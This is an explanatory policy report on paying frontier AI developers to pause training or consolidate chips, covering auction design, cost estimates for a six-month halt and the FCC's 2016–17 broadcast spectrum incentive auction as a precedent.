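# Paying AI developers to pause or consolidate training compute: auctions, buy-backs and their problems

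## What would be bought, and why payment is considered

Paying AI developers to pause is a proposal for slowing the development of advanced artificial intelligence. A government or another funder would pay companies to stop large training runs for a period, to give up some of their chips, or to move chips to sites that inspectors can monitor. The sellers would be frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Most proposals for regulating AI would restrict what these companies may do and leave them to bear the cost, whereas under this one the public or a donor would bear it and developers could refuse the offer.

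The money would buy, directly or indirectly, a cut in training compute, the computation used to train a model. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications a chip performs.

### Why compute is the thing to buy

Developing a frontier model requires skilled people, data, algorithms and a great many chips. A buyer could hardly pay to take an algorithm out of use, since the seller can keep a copy and someone else may soon discover the same method. Chips are physical objects that draw power and have owners, and a seller who hands one over no longer has it.

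Few firms make advanced AI chips, and few own them in the quantities needed to train frontier models. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article by members of a research group that thinks a long global pause is feasible, notes that a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the lithography machines used to make all advanced chips. It also estimates that going well beyond today's frontier models would take hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI build most of the leading American models, so a buyer would have only a few main American sellers to deal with.

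Developers also spend so much on compute that the spending is hard to hide. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece, repeats reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable. But a developer with non-cancellable contracts saves little on hardware by not training, so it will want either a payment that covers idle chips or permission to use them for something else.

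In 2023, John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution doubted that anyone could police a halt. He argued that data and computing power are easy to get and have endless innocent uses, so violations would stay hidden unless a whistleblower came forward. That seems right for small models, and the Mint article concedes that one computer training a small AI may escape detection. His argument is much less convincing for a fleet of several hundred thousand chips. A harder problem is that better algorithms get more capability out of each FLOP, so a fixed limit on training compute restrains developers less each year.

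### Four possible purchases

The simplest option is a paid pause, a contract under which a developer takes money not to run training above a set limit for a set time. *How to pace the US frontier*, from AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and policy scenarios, describes a similar pause imposed by government order. It suggests a simple test for compliance: the company uses all its compute for inference, the running of finished models, for outside customers. The developer keeps its chips and its revenue. It could also generate training data for later use, and its engineers would continue to find more efficient ways to run models. A buyer who pays for a six-month pause may therefore see a burst of training once it ends.

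A buyer could instead ask a company to use a smaller share of its compute for training. In the AI Futures Project's example, a company reserves 70 percent of its compute for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves 5 percent for making models more capable. The company must publish the code and results of the safety work, with limited exceptions. Auditors then do not have to decide what counts as safety research, because a company that used the safety share for capability research would fund the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors. The group proposes the two reserved shares as legal minimums, without payment.

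A funder paying developers to cut compute would have to decide which use of it should shrink. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving compute from customers to safety research early lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the starting risk is milder. The best rule tested that also cuts capability research did at most one percentage point better within the same limit on lost customer services. If that result holds, a funder might do nearly as well by paying for safety work and leaving capability research alone. However, the starting risks are assumptions, and the result needs checking in other models because it would weaken the case for pausing.

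Buying the chips outright removes the question of how the seller uses them. The clearest statement of this idea in the AI debate came in April 2026 from David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable. Krueger wants governments to dismantle the supply chain for advanced chips, ideally under an international commitment that lets countries check on one another. He suggested buy-outs for the companies involved and buy-backs, perhaps at a large mark-up, for people who hand over chips that the authorities had lost track of. He gave no prices or procedure for setting them. He warned that delay would make the plan less effective, since more chips will be in circulation and some will escape any collection.

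A milder version would replace the hardware. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed that for perhaps ten years factories stop making chips that can train models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones, as two of the researchers explain in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. The older chips would still have to be collected, and a buy-back is one way to do that. A buyer would probably price them in H100-equivalents, a unit of capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 processor, because chips of different generations differ widely in speed.

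In chip consolidation, the owner keeps its AI chips running but moves them into a small number of declared and monitored sites, with or without a change of ownership. The buyer pays for the move and for the right to monitor the sites. Consolidation does not slow training by itself, but a buyer of either a pause or a lower training share would need some way to tell what the chips are being used for. *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* in The New Indian Express observes that a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

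### Why developers who want to slow down keep racing

Many of the likely sellers say they would prefer a slower pace. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the risk of losing to rivals stops a laboratory from slowing alone, though everyone may be safer if all slow down together.

Suppose two developers each value the outcome at 10 if both race and 12 if both pause, because both think haste is dangerous. If only one races, it gets 15 and the other gets 4. Each developer does better by racing whatever its rival does, since it gets 10 instead of 4 if the rival races and 15 instead of 12 if the rival pauses. Both therefore race and end up with 10, though both would have preferred 12.

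Unlike an appeal to conscience, a payment changes those payoffs. A payment above 6 makes pausing the better choice whatever the rival does, because 4 plus the payment then exceeds 10. If the developer is certain that its rival has stopped, a payment above 3 is enough. The amount a developer would accept therefore depends on what it believes about the others, and a buyer who can convince it that they have stopped can pay less.

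The race may be structured differently, which would change what payment could achieve. The New Indian Express article summarises a preprint from the university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, that models a race between two players. The outcome depends on the capability gap, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and doubt about whether the prize exists. Both players may pause, both may race, both may prefer to pause but fear exploitation, or the leader may pause while the laggard races. When mutual fear is the obstacle, the players need assurance more than money. If the 15 above were 11, each developer would stop without payment once it was sure the other would stop too. If only the laggard races, the payment has to reach the laggard, who may answer to a different government.

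American officials describe that last case. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic had set out a similar condition in June but drew a different conclusion. They said a meaningful pause needs several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop on the same terms, and each must be able to verify that the others have stopped, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Calls for Frontier AI Freeze to Prevent Self-Building Tech*. Paying one American company to pause would meet none of these requirements.

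### Payment beside a ban, a tax and a pledge

Governments have other tools that cost the treasury less. A ban puts the expense on the developer, but Villasenor argued that no American agency had clear legal authority to impose one and that a court challenge would follow at once. The government has since shown some leverage over releases. In 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. A tax on training compute would raise money, as would a sale of permits, but a developer that expects a huge prize for finishing first may simply pay the tax. A voluntary pledge costs the government nothing. *Coordinated Pausing* describes versions that range from public pressure on developers to a legal duty to stop when tests reveal dangerous capabilities, but competitors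 who agree among themselves to slow down risk breaking US antitrust law, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns. The advantage of payment is that the developer consents, so it has less reason to sue, and the contract can include inspection. But payment rewards the people who create the risk, and a company that expects the state to buy its chips has a reason to acquire more of them. This objection is strongest against a standing offer and weaker against a single purchase limited to capacity that existed before the scheme was announced. Even then, some of the richest companies in the world would be taking public money to stop doing something their own leaders call dangerous.

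### A reverse auction with three sellers

A funder who decides to pay must still set a price. The developer knows its pause cost, the smallest payment it would accept to pause, and has an incentive to exaggerate it. The standard remedy is a reverse auction, in which sellers compete for a single buyer by asking for less.

Suppose a funder wants one cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents kept free of training for six months. Three developers each own such a cluster, and pausing would cost them $200 million, $300 million and $500 million respectively. Each submits a sealed bid. The lowest bidder wins, and the funder pays it the second-lowest bid. If all three bid their true costs, the first developer wins and receives $300 million, which is $100 million more than its cost of pausing.

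The first developer could not have done better with another bid. If it had asked for $250 million, it would still have won and received $300 million, because its own bid does not set its payment. If it had asked for $350 million, the second developer would have won and the first would have gained nothing. The second developer could not have done better either. To win, it would have had to bid below $200 million, and it would then have received $200 million for a pause that costs it $300 million.

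The same reasoning applies to any seller with cost *c* whose lowest rival bid is *m*. If the seller bids below *m*, it wins and is paid *m*, for a gain of *m* − *c*. By bidding *c*, it wins exactly when *m* is above *c*, which is when winning is profitable. No other bid does better, so the seller doesn't need to guess what its rivals will ask. If the funder instead paid each winner its own bid, the first developer would try to ask for just under $300 million, and if it guessed wrong, the contract could go to a seller with higher costs.

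The reserve price is the most the buyer will pay. The buyer sets it before seeing the bids so that the bids cannot influence it. With a reserve of $250 million, the first developer still wins but receives $250 million. With a reserve of $150 million, the buyer makes no purchase.

A feasibility constraint is a condition that the accepted bids must meet together for the purchase to achieve its aim. Pausing one developer achieves very little if its two rivals keep training, so the funder might insist that all three accept, or that the accepted bids cover nine-tenths of frontier training compute. If it needs all three, there is no losing bid to set the price, and each developer can hold out for more. A seller's cost can also depend on what the others do, although the simple auction assumes it does not. In the race described earlier, the same developer wanted more than 6 to stop if its rival kept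 racing, but only a little over 3 if its rival did not.

### Where matters stood in late 2026

*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28, 2026. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki signed it, and both companies endorsed it. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signatories he had spoken to do not want a pause.

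In September, Amodei went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed within days. Altman added that pacing does not mean stopping (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Of the four purchases, these sellers therefore sound most open to using a lower share of their compute for training.

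President Trump rejected the call. In Ireland on September 13, he said that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that "negative forces" were raising dangers that would not materialise, Stanciuc reports. His administration preferred a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. On December 3 officials met the six companies that had signed it and announced deadlines for hiring an auditor and convening board committees, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the announced milestones limits how much anyone trains.

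Anthropic slowed down a little without being paid. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. A funder who had paid for that delay would have paid for something Anthropic was willing to do for free. Amodei called the delay substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but in the same essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, though one day's trading in a company that had listed eleven days earlier is weak evidence of what a pause costs.

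As of early December 2026, no government or private funder appears to have publicly offered to pay a developer to stop. In July, Trump hinted that AI companies might make a "contribution" to the American public but gave few details, according to Chow (2026), in *Trump hints at public ‘contribution’ from US AI firms, sparking speculation*. This is the closest the White House has come to a financial proposal, and the money would come from the companies.

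## The cost of a six-month halt to frontier training

Nobody has yet sold a pause, so a buyer has no past price to use as a guide. The buyer can still make a rough estimate from the finances that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Suppose the buyer wants OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) to halt frontier training for six months in 2026.

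During the halt, each developer keeps paying for the chips and researchers it would have used. It must still do the missed research afterwards, so it pays for six months of research twice. It can offset this with whatever it earns from using the freed chips to serve customers. Its next model also arrives late, so it loses sales until it catches up, and some customers may switch permanently to a rival.

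The calculation does not include cloud companies' spending on data centres as a separate cost. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, and their rent already reflects that spending, so adding both would count the same chips twice. Google and Meta own their chips, but a market rent can stand in for the cost of ownership.

### The rent on research chips

The median estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents for the five developers at the end of 2025. These estimates are very uncertain, and DeepMind alone could have had anything from 1 million to 2.5 million.

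Only part of this capacity does research. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025. Anthropic devoted at least 66 percent of its compute bill to training, research and its own use of Claude in the first half of 2026, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. (Half-year figures in a prospectus are normally unaudited.)

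The rent per chip is harder to estimate. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median posted price in November 2026 at $1.60 an hour for chips released between 2020 and 2023, including the H100, and $5.45 for newer ones. IntuitionLabs found October list prices for the H100 of $3.99 an hour at two smaller providers and $5.97 for prepaid blocks at Amazon.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that large customers pay far less than list price. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Spread over the 1.19 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates it had in December 2025, that is about $1.72 per chip-hour, or less if its fleet grew after that. So $1.60 is a reasonable figure for all five.

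If half of the 6.1 million chips do research, renting that half for six months (4,380 hours) at $1.60 per chip-hour would cost about $21 billion.

That is the low estimate, which assumes a halt at the start of the year. OpenAI's capacity quadrupled in 2025, and Anthropic's compute costs in the second quarter of 2026 were four times those of a year earlier. If all five companies grew at that pace, their fleets doubled in six months. If two-thirds of the chips were used for research, a halt starting in July would cover about 8.2 million chips and $57 billion in rent.

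A buyer would like to tie its offer to a public price, but most large deals are private. Salmon (2025), in *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute*, described AI companies phoning a cloud provider for a quote. He reported that the auction theorist Paul Milgrom's company, Auctionomics, was planning an exchange with OneChronos, a firm that builds trading venues. Bidders could state alternatives, such as more hours on older chips if new ones cost too much.

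SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* introduced an index of one-year H100 rental prices, which had risen 40 percent. An index of signed contracts would serve the buyer better than list prices, which a provider can raise at will. Amazon, for example, posts some of those list prices and is also one of Anthropic's largest backers.

### Chips that go on earning

A developer that halts training can use the chips to serve customers instead. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers and took in $16.29 billion, almost $7 for each dollar of serving cost. After deducting partner fees and marketing, a chip moved from research to serving customers would cover its rent if it earned about a fifth of what the serving chips earn now. Anthropic also reports that demand exceeds its compute.

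Developers would not find a paying user for every freed chip. The five developers' research chips made up about 15 percent of the world stock, which Epoch AI estimates at around 20 million H100-equivalents, and so much new supply would lower prices. A developer could also sublet chips to outsiders, but the contract would have to ban training on them. The low case therefore assumes that the freed chips earn back all of their rent, and the high case assumes that they earn back half.

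Switching the chips off entirely would cost much more than halting only training. Anthropic and OpenAI have combined annualized sales of roughly $115 billion, so a six-month shutdown would cost them about $57 billion in sales while they still owed most of their rent. Many customers would have to switch suppliers immediately. A funder that wants less training has little reason to pay for a complete shutdown, unless it cannot tell whether chips are training models or serving customers and would trust only seeing them all switched off.

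At the other extreme, the contract could forbid only the final training runs that produce released models. Epoch AI estimates that these runs took about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. At that ratio, the rent at stake would be $2 billion to $6 billion instead of $21 billion to $57 billion. But the developer could spend the six months on experiments and synthetic data, then start a better run the day the contract ended.

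### Late models, staff and lost ground

The sales a developer loses when a model is late depend on how much of its growth comes from new models. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $65 billion at the end of July and OpenAI's was about $50 billion in September, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*. Both figures are unaudited, and the companies calculate them differently. Investors had estimated OpenAI's revenue at $70 billion until the company corrected them.

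Anthropic's revenue grew about 45 percent between the second and third quarters, according to press reports cited in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. If both companies grew at that rate for two more quarters, they would sell about $45 billion more than if their revenue stayed flat. Suppose a tenth of those extra sales depends on new models in the low case and half in the high case. Anthropic keeps about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. At that margin, the halt would cost the two companies about $3 billion in the low case and $15 billion in the high case.

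Staff add less to the cost. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $2.9 billion on staff and other non-compute costs in 2025, though it calls the calculation somewhat speculative. Six months of that spending, scaled up to five developers by their chip counts, is a little over $7 billion. The low case leaves this out because it assumes researchers would move to useful safety work.

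The hardest cost to estimate is what developers would lose by falling behind rivals. At the offer price in November, investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, and OpenAI's last reported valuation was $852 billion. The loss would be about $118 billion if a halt permanently reduced each company's value by 5 percent, and zero if neither lost any business permanently.

| Part of the pause cost ($ billion) | Low case | High case |
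|---|---|---|
| Rent on research chips | 21 | 57 |
| Less earnings from customers on those chips | −21 | −28 |
| Profit lost while the next model is late | 3 | 15 |
| Staff | 0 | 7 |
| Lasting loss to rivals | 0 | 118 |
| Total | 3 | 169 |

The last two totals differ by a factor of nearly sixty, mostly because of the guessed percentage of company value. Each percentage point adds about $24 billion. Rent matters less than one would expect, because the freed chips can also earn more when rent is higher. Both totals are probably too low, because they leave out lost sales and competitive position at Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, whose AI income is mixed with other business.

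The low case underestimates the cost for another reason. Anthropic could already earn more from customers by moving chips out of research, and it chooses not to. It must therefore value the research more than those extra sales, so a pause would cost it something even if the freed chips earned more than they cost to rent. We can't infer how much from this choice.

Without the lasting loss to rivals, the high case comes to about $51 billion. The cost would be closer to that figure if all the developers stopped together, since they could not then lose customers to one another. That sum is about what Congress set aside for the American chip industry in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, and roughly twice NASA's annual budget. A government could pay it once without much trouble, but renewing the halt every six months would cost about $100 billion a year even if the developers stopped growing.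 A group of wealthy donors could perhaps pay for the low case. A buyer would base its reserve price on what the halt was worth to it, so neither figure is an offer price.

### The AI Futures Project's compute shares

The AI Futures Project's proposal of August 2026 would legally require developers to reserve minimum shares of their compute, perhaps 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research. This would achieve much of the effect of a paid halt without paying anyone. The group regards a full pause as a stopgap until rules that let some training resume are ready. It lists subsidies among the ways to influence developers but works out only the mandates in detail.

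The group suggests starting the safety share at around 5 percent and raising it once the published work looks useful. A share that small would do little harm even if companies spent all of it on making models more capable. Companies would also have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. Otherwise a friendly customer could use the 70 percent to produce training data and give it to the company.

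The proposal would restrict Anthropic more than OpenAI. Anthropic's customers, including people who use Claude for free, took at most about a third of its compute in the first half of 2026, so requiring at least 70 percent to go to customers would more than double their share. OpenAI would only have to raise its customers' share from about half to 70 percent. A funder compensating both companies for the same rule would owe Anthropic more per chip, although Anthropic would also earn more from the extra sales.

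The group concedes that stockpiled training data and continued efficiency gains would weaken even a full pause. This is a problem for a paid pause, because work that a developer can do before or during the halt lowers both what the pause costs the developer and its value to the funder, but the asking price may not fall.

Publication may also make safety experiments less relevant to the models that matter, because researchers may leave out their company's best code to avoid leaking it. The group would let outside auditors approve exceptions to publication.

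A fixed percentage also adds most of its extra time early, when models are relatively weak. The group thinks time is worth more later, when AI systems can help with safety research and a mistake could do more damage. This gives a buyer who can afford only one six-month halt a reason to wait. But fleets and revenues are growing so fast that the same halt would probably cost several times more a year later.

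### Why sellers would ask different prices

The leading developer has more to lose from a halt than its followers do, because its customers pay for the best model and a halt gives others time to match it. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. A six-month halt would use up about half of that year. The leading American developer could therefore reasonably ask to be compensated for the risk of losing its lead to China, even if every American rival also stopped.

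A follower may already be renting its chips to someone else. SpaceXAI, which had the smallest fleet of the five at the end of 2025, has agreed to rent Nvidia chips to Anthropic. At full delivery, which Anthropic expected in December 2026, the rent is about $3.1 billion a month, or almost $19 billion over six months. To get those chips out of frontier training, a funder could pay SpaceXAI to end the lease or pay Anthropic not to train on them. The funder should avoid paying both, since SpaceXAI would claim for the chips as their owner and Anthropic would claim for the same chips as their user.

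Anthropic can end this lease on 90 days' notice once its initial periods expire in January and March 2027, so the cost of a halt that began after that need not include six months of rent. Most of its other large contracts can't be ended this way. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five biggest will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity is delivered, more than twice Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue. Dario Amodei has said that a company goes bankrupt if it buys compute for tenfold annual growth and gets fivefold growth. A developer in that position would need to be paid for the risk of insolvency as well as expected lost profit.

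A company about to sell shares has a further reason to ask for more. Investors pay for growth, so a halt just before the sale would lower the share price. Anthropic raised about $79 billion for itself in its November listing, so a price 5 percent lower would have cost it about $4 billion in cash and reduced the value of its existing owners' shares by some $75 billion on paper. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company nevertheless disclosed before the listing that it had delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to protect it from theft. It also warned that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. OpenAI, which has signalled a listing in early 2027, now has the same reason to ask for more.

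A company that has raised money by selling shares can more easily afford to wait. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over training and said the sale had strengthened the company's finances. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must also weigh its shareholders' interests against those of the people its conduct affects. Its directors could perhaps defend accepting a payment smaller than the halt's cost to shareholders, which would be harder at a company with an ordinary duty to its owners.

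A buyer cannot check such claims against the share price. Anthropic's shares fell about 13 percent on their first day, from an opening price of $111.50, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), to just over $97 at the close, as Stan reports. A buyer could not distinguish the 5 percent loss assumed in the high case from movements of that size.

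### Cash, credits and instalments

Cash is the simplest way to pay, and a developer would probably accept a smaller payment in cash than in any other form, since it can spend cash on anything. But the developer may spend it on more chips, in which case the funder could be financing a faster race after the six-month halt. At $1.60 per H100-hour, $10 billion would rent about 700,000 H100-equivalents for a year, more than half of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

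A government could instead buy use of the models for its agencies, hospitals or universities. Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of sales after serving costs, so $1 billion of extra usage would leave it about as well off as $850 million in cash, and the government would get the usage as well as the halt. The purchase would not compensate Anthropic for the halt if the company would have sold the same capacity to someone else at the same price.

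Credits for safety work pay for chips used for published research. The AI Futures Project would let companies donate their safety share to outside nonprofits, and a funder could pay the rent on chips used this way. But a developer makes little profit from results that its competitors can read, so the credits cover the rent without compensating the developer for a delayed model or for losing ground to competitors.

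Paying in monthly instalments lets inspectors check each month's compliance before the next payment. It also suits a halt of uncertain length, because the contract could be extended month by month. Amodei, for example, has said he may extend Anthropic's current delay if safety and security work is not far enough along by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

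Equal instalments give a developer less reason to keep pausing as the months pass. Suppose the buyer pays $6 billion in six monthly instalments of $1 billion, and resuming in the last month is worth $2 billion to the developer. When that month begins, the developer has only $1 billion left to lose, so it will resume. If the buyer instead pays $500 million a month and holds back $3 billion until the end, the developer still has $3.5 billion to lose and does better to wait. A developer with large bills may ask for a higher total in return for being paid later.

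## The US broadcast spectrum auction of 2016–17

From March 2016 to March 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, ran an auction to buy airwaves back from television stations. It paid 175 stations about $10.1 billion and sold the cleared frequencies to wireless companies for almost twice that. The FCC could accept a set of bids only if the stations staying on the air could fit into the remaining channels. A funder that needs several AI developers to pause together would also have to impose a condition on the whole set of bids, and this is the best-documented large auction in which a buyer did so.

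Each station held a licence to broadcast on a 6 MHz slice of spectrum in one area. By 2010 only about a tenth of American households with a television still relied on broadcasts, while smartphones were using more and more data. Wireless companies wanted one continuous block of frequencies across the country, but the stations willing to sell were scattered over many channels. The FCC therefore planned to buy out some stations and move the rest to lower channels, a process it called repacking. *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* (Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues, 2025) notes that an auction spared the FCC from estimating what each station was worth, and that a voluntary sale is fairly hard to challenge in court.

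Stations could choose whether to sell, but the FCC could make those that didn't sell change channels. It assigned new channels to 957 of them, according to TelecomTV's *FCC announces results of world's first broadcast incentive auction*. Congress had told the FCC to preserve each station's audience, and the FCC took this to mean that the channel changes could reduce the population a station reached by at most 0.5 percent.

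### Falling offers and frozen prices

The FCC began by offering the stations high prices, up to $900 million for a single licence, and lowered its offers round by round. A station that found its latest offer too low could leave the auction and stay on the air, and the FCC then owed it a channel. Before lowering a station's offer, the FCC checked by computer whether a channel remained for that station alongside all those that had already left. It lowered the offer if one did, and otherwise froze the price and paid it to the station for its licence.

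Doraszelski and colleagues give an example with three stations and one free channel, which only one of them can use. Suppose station A is worth $100 million to its owner, B is worth $300 million and C is worth $500 million. The FCC offers each station $900 million and then lowers the price. At $500 million, C leaves the auction and takes the channel. That leaves no room for A or B, so the FCC freezes their prices and pays them $500 million each, or $1 billion in total.

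In the real auction, stations received different offers in the same round. The FCC lowered a single base price *P*, which started at 900, and offered station *j* the amount φ*ⱼ* × *P*. The weight φ*ⱼ* was

φ*ⱼ* = 17.253 × √(population reached × number of interference conflicts)

A station therefore received twice the offer of a similar station if it conflicted with four times as many others. The FCC wanted stations with many conflicts to stay in the auction longer because it is hard to find channels for them if they remain on the air. It used population as a rough guide to a station's value as a business.

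The channel check was hard to compute. Nearby stations interfere with each other if they use the same channel, and sometimes if they use neighbouring ones. Assigning every station a channel is like colouring a map so that no two adjacent countries share a colour. The auction's version had 2,990 American and Canadian stations and more than a million constraints. In the worst case, the time known methods need to solve such a problem grows exponentially with its size. The auction required about 75,000 of these checks.

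The FCC used a purpose-built program, SATFC, which saved time by reusing parts of solutions to similar problems. *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* (Newman 2017) reports that SATFC solved more than 95 percent of the problems in simulated auctions within the short time allowed. When the program ran out of time, the FCC assumed that the station did not fit and froze its price. The FCC might therefore pay too much for a station it could have left on the air, but it would never promise a station a channel that was not available.

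### Why honest bidding was easy to recognise

Suppose the owner of a single station would sell it for $300 million or more. While the offer is above $300 million, staying in the auction carries no risk, because the owner can still leave when the offer next falls. Once the offer is below $300 million, staying can only lead to a sale at a loss. The owner should therefore stay until the offer reaches $300 million and then leave.

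Milgrom and Segal (2020), in *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation*, explain that a station owner needs to know only that its offer will never rise and that it may leave whenever the offer falls. The owner does not have to understand the channel-fitting program or trust the FCC to follow its own rules for cutting prices. Both economists advised the FCC on the auction's design.

Shengwu Li defined this property precisely in 2017. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at any point where another strategy would first depart from it, the worst result of keeping to it is at least as good as the best result of departing. If the offer falls to $290 million, the best the owner can do by staying is to leave later with no gain, and leaving now guarantees the same result. If the offer is $350 million, leaving gains the owner nothing, while staying and bidding honestly cannot turn out worse.

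The sealed-bid auction described earlier, which pays the lowest bidder the second-lowest bid, fails Li's test, even though honest bidding is the best strategy there too. A seller with a cost of $200 million might ask for $250 million, win and make a profit, while an honest bid might lose and earn nothing. The seller can see that honesty is never worse only by comparing both bids against the same rival bids. Milgrom and Segal cite laboratory experiments in which people often got this wrong, even with a single object for sale, but bid honestly in an open auction with rising prices.

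This mattered because the FCC needed hundreds of small broadcasters, few of which were likely to hire auction consultants. Of 2,194 eligible stations, 1,029 took part. About 54 percent of independently owned stations participated, compared with 40 percent of chain-owned stations. The simple rules may have helped attract independent owners, but their stations may also have been less valuable. One chain, E. W. Scripps, stayed out because it thought prices were too low, according to Fortune's *FCC’s TV-for-Mobile Auction* (2017).

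A falling-price auction also hides the lowest price each winner would have accepted, since a station stops answering offers once its price freezes. Milgrom and Segal count this as an advantage, partly because it lets the government conceal politically awkward windfalls, though taxpayers may disagree.

### The design the FCC rejected

The main alternative was a Vickrey auction, which extends the sealed-bid auction above to purchases from several sellers. Each seller names a price, and the buyer accepts the cheapest set of bids that meets its feasibility constraint. Each winner receives the highest price it could have named and still won.

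A Vickrey auction can be expensive when the buyer needs several sellers together. Milgrom and Segal describe three stations in a line, with one channel available. The two outer stations are far enough apart to share it, but neither can share it with the middle station, so the FCC must buy either the middle station or both outer ones. If the western station is worth $10 million, the eastern one $30 million and the middle one $80 million, the cheapest choice is to buy the two outer stations. The FCC would pay each of them the most it could have asked before the middle station became the better buy, which is $50 million for the western station and $70 million for the eastern one, a total of $120 million.

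Suppose instead that the FCC uses falling offers and always offers the middle station twice as much as each outer station, because the middle station conflicts with twice as many stations. The middle station leaves the auction when its offer reaches $80 million. The outer stations' offers are then $40 million each, so the FCC buys the same two stations for a total of $80 million.

With different station values, the falling offers can lead to a worse choice. If the eastern station were worth $60 million, it would leave first, when the middle station's offer stood at $120 million. The FCC would then have to pay $120 million for the middle station. The outer stations are worth only $70 million together, and a Vickrey auction would have bought them for $90 million. Milgrom and Segal prove that no auction with falling offers can always choose the best set when one seller is useful only in combination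 with another. AI developers are sellers of this kind if a pause is useful only when all of them pause.

Milgrom, Segal and the computer scientists Neil Newman and Kevin Leyton-Brown compared the two designs on realistic data in *Assessing Economic Outcomes in Simulated Reverse Clock Auctions for Radio Spectrum* (2017). They simulated auctions among 202 stations in and around New York, few enough to compute the Vickrey result exactly. In five simulations, the stations bought under the FCC's design were worth 5 percent more on average than the cheapest possible set, but the FCC paid 24 percent less than in a Vickrey auction. Each Vickrey auction took more than 90 days of processor time, compared with about an hour and a half for each FCC auction.

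The Vickrey prices were impossible to compute accurately enough for the whole country. Each winner's payment depends on the difference between two totals for about 2,000 stations, so a 1 percent error in one total would change the payment by 20 times the value of an average station.

The team also found that weighting the offers by population and interference made the spectrum significantly cheaper. However, the team was testing its own auction design, in one region, and assumed that every station had a separate owner who bid honestly. It left open whether the results would hold with other station values, lower participation or different clearing targets.

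### Selling the airwaves to pay for them

The FCC paid for the purchase by selling the cleared spectrum in a second auction, the forward auction, in which wireless companies bid prices up. It first set a target for how much spectrum to clear, then ran the reverse auction to learn what the stations would cost and the forward auction to learn what the spectrum would sell for. If the revenue was too low, the FCC reduced the target and resumed bidding. A lower target left more channels for television, so some stations with frozen prices could fit in again and the FCC's offers to them could keep falling.

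The revenue had to cover the payments to stations, the cost of moving the others to new channels, the FCC's expenses and funding for a public-safety network. The FCC also required a minimum price for spectrum in the 40 largest areas. The auction needed four stages to satisfy these conditions, according to FCC figures reported by Doraszelski and colleagues.

| Stage | Spectrum to clear (MHz) | Stations' price ($ billion) | Wireless companies' bids ($ billion) |
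|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 | 86.4 | 23.1 |
| 2 | 114 | 54.6 | 21.5 |
| 3 | 108 | 40.3 | 19.7 |
| 4 | 84 | 10.1 | 19.6 |

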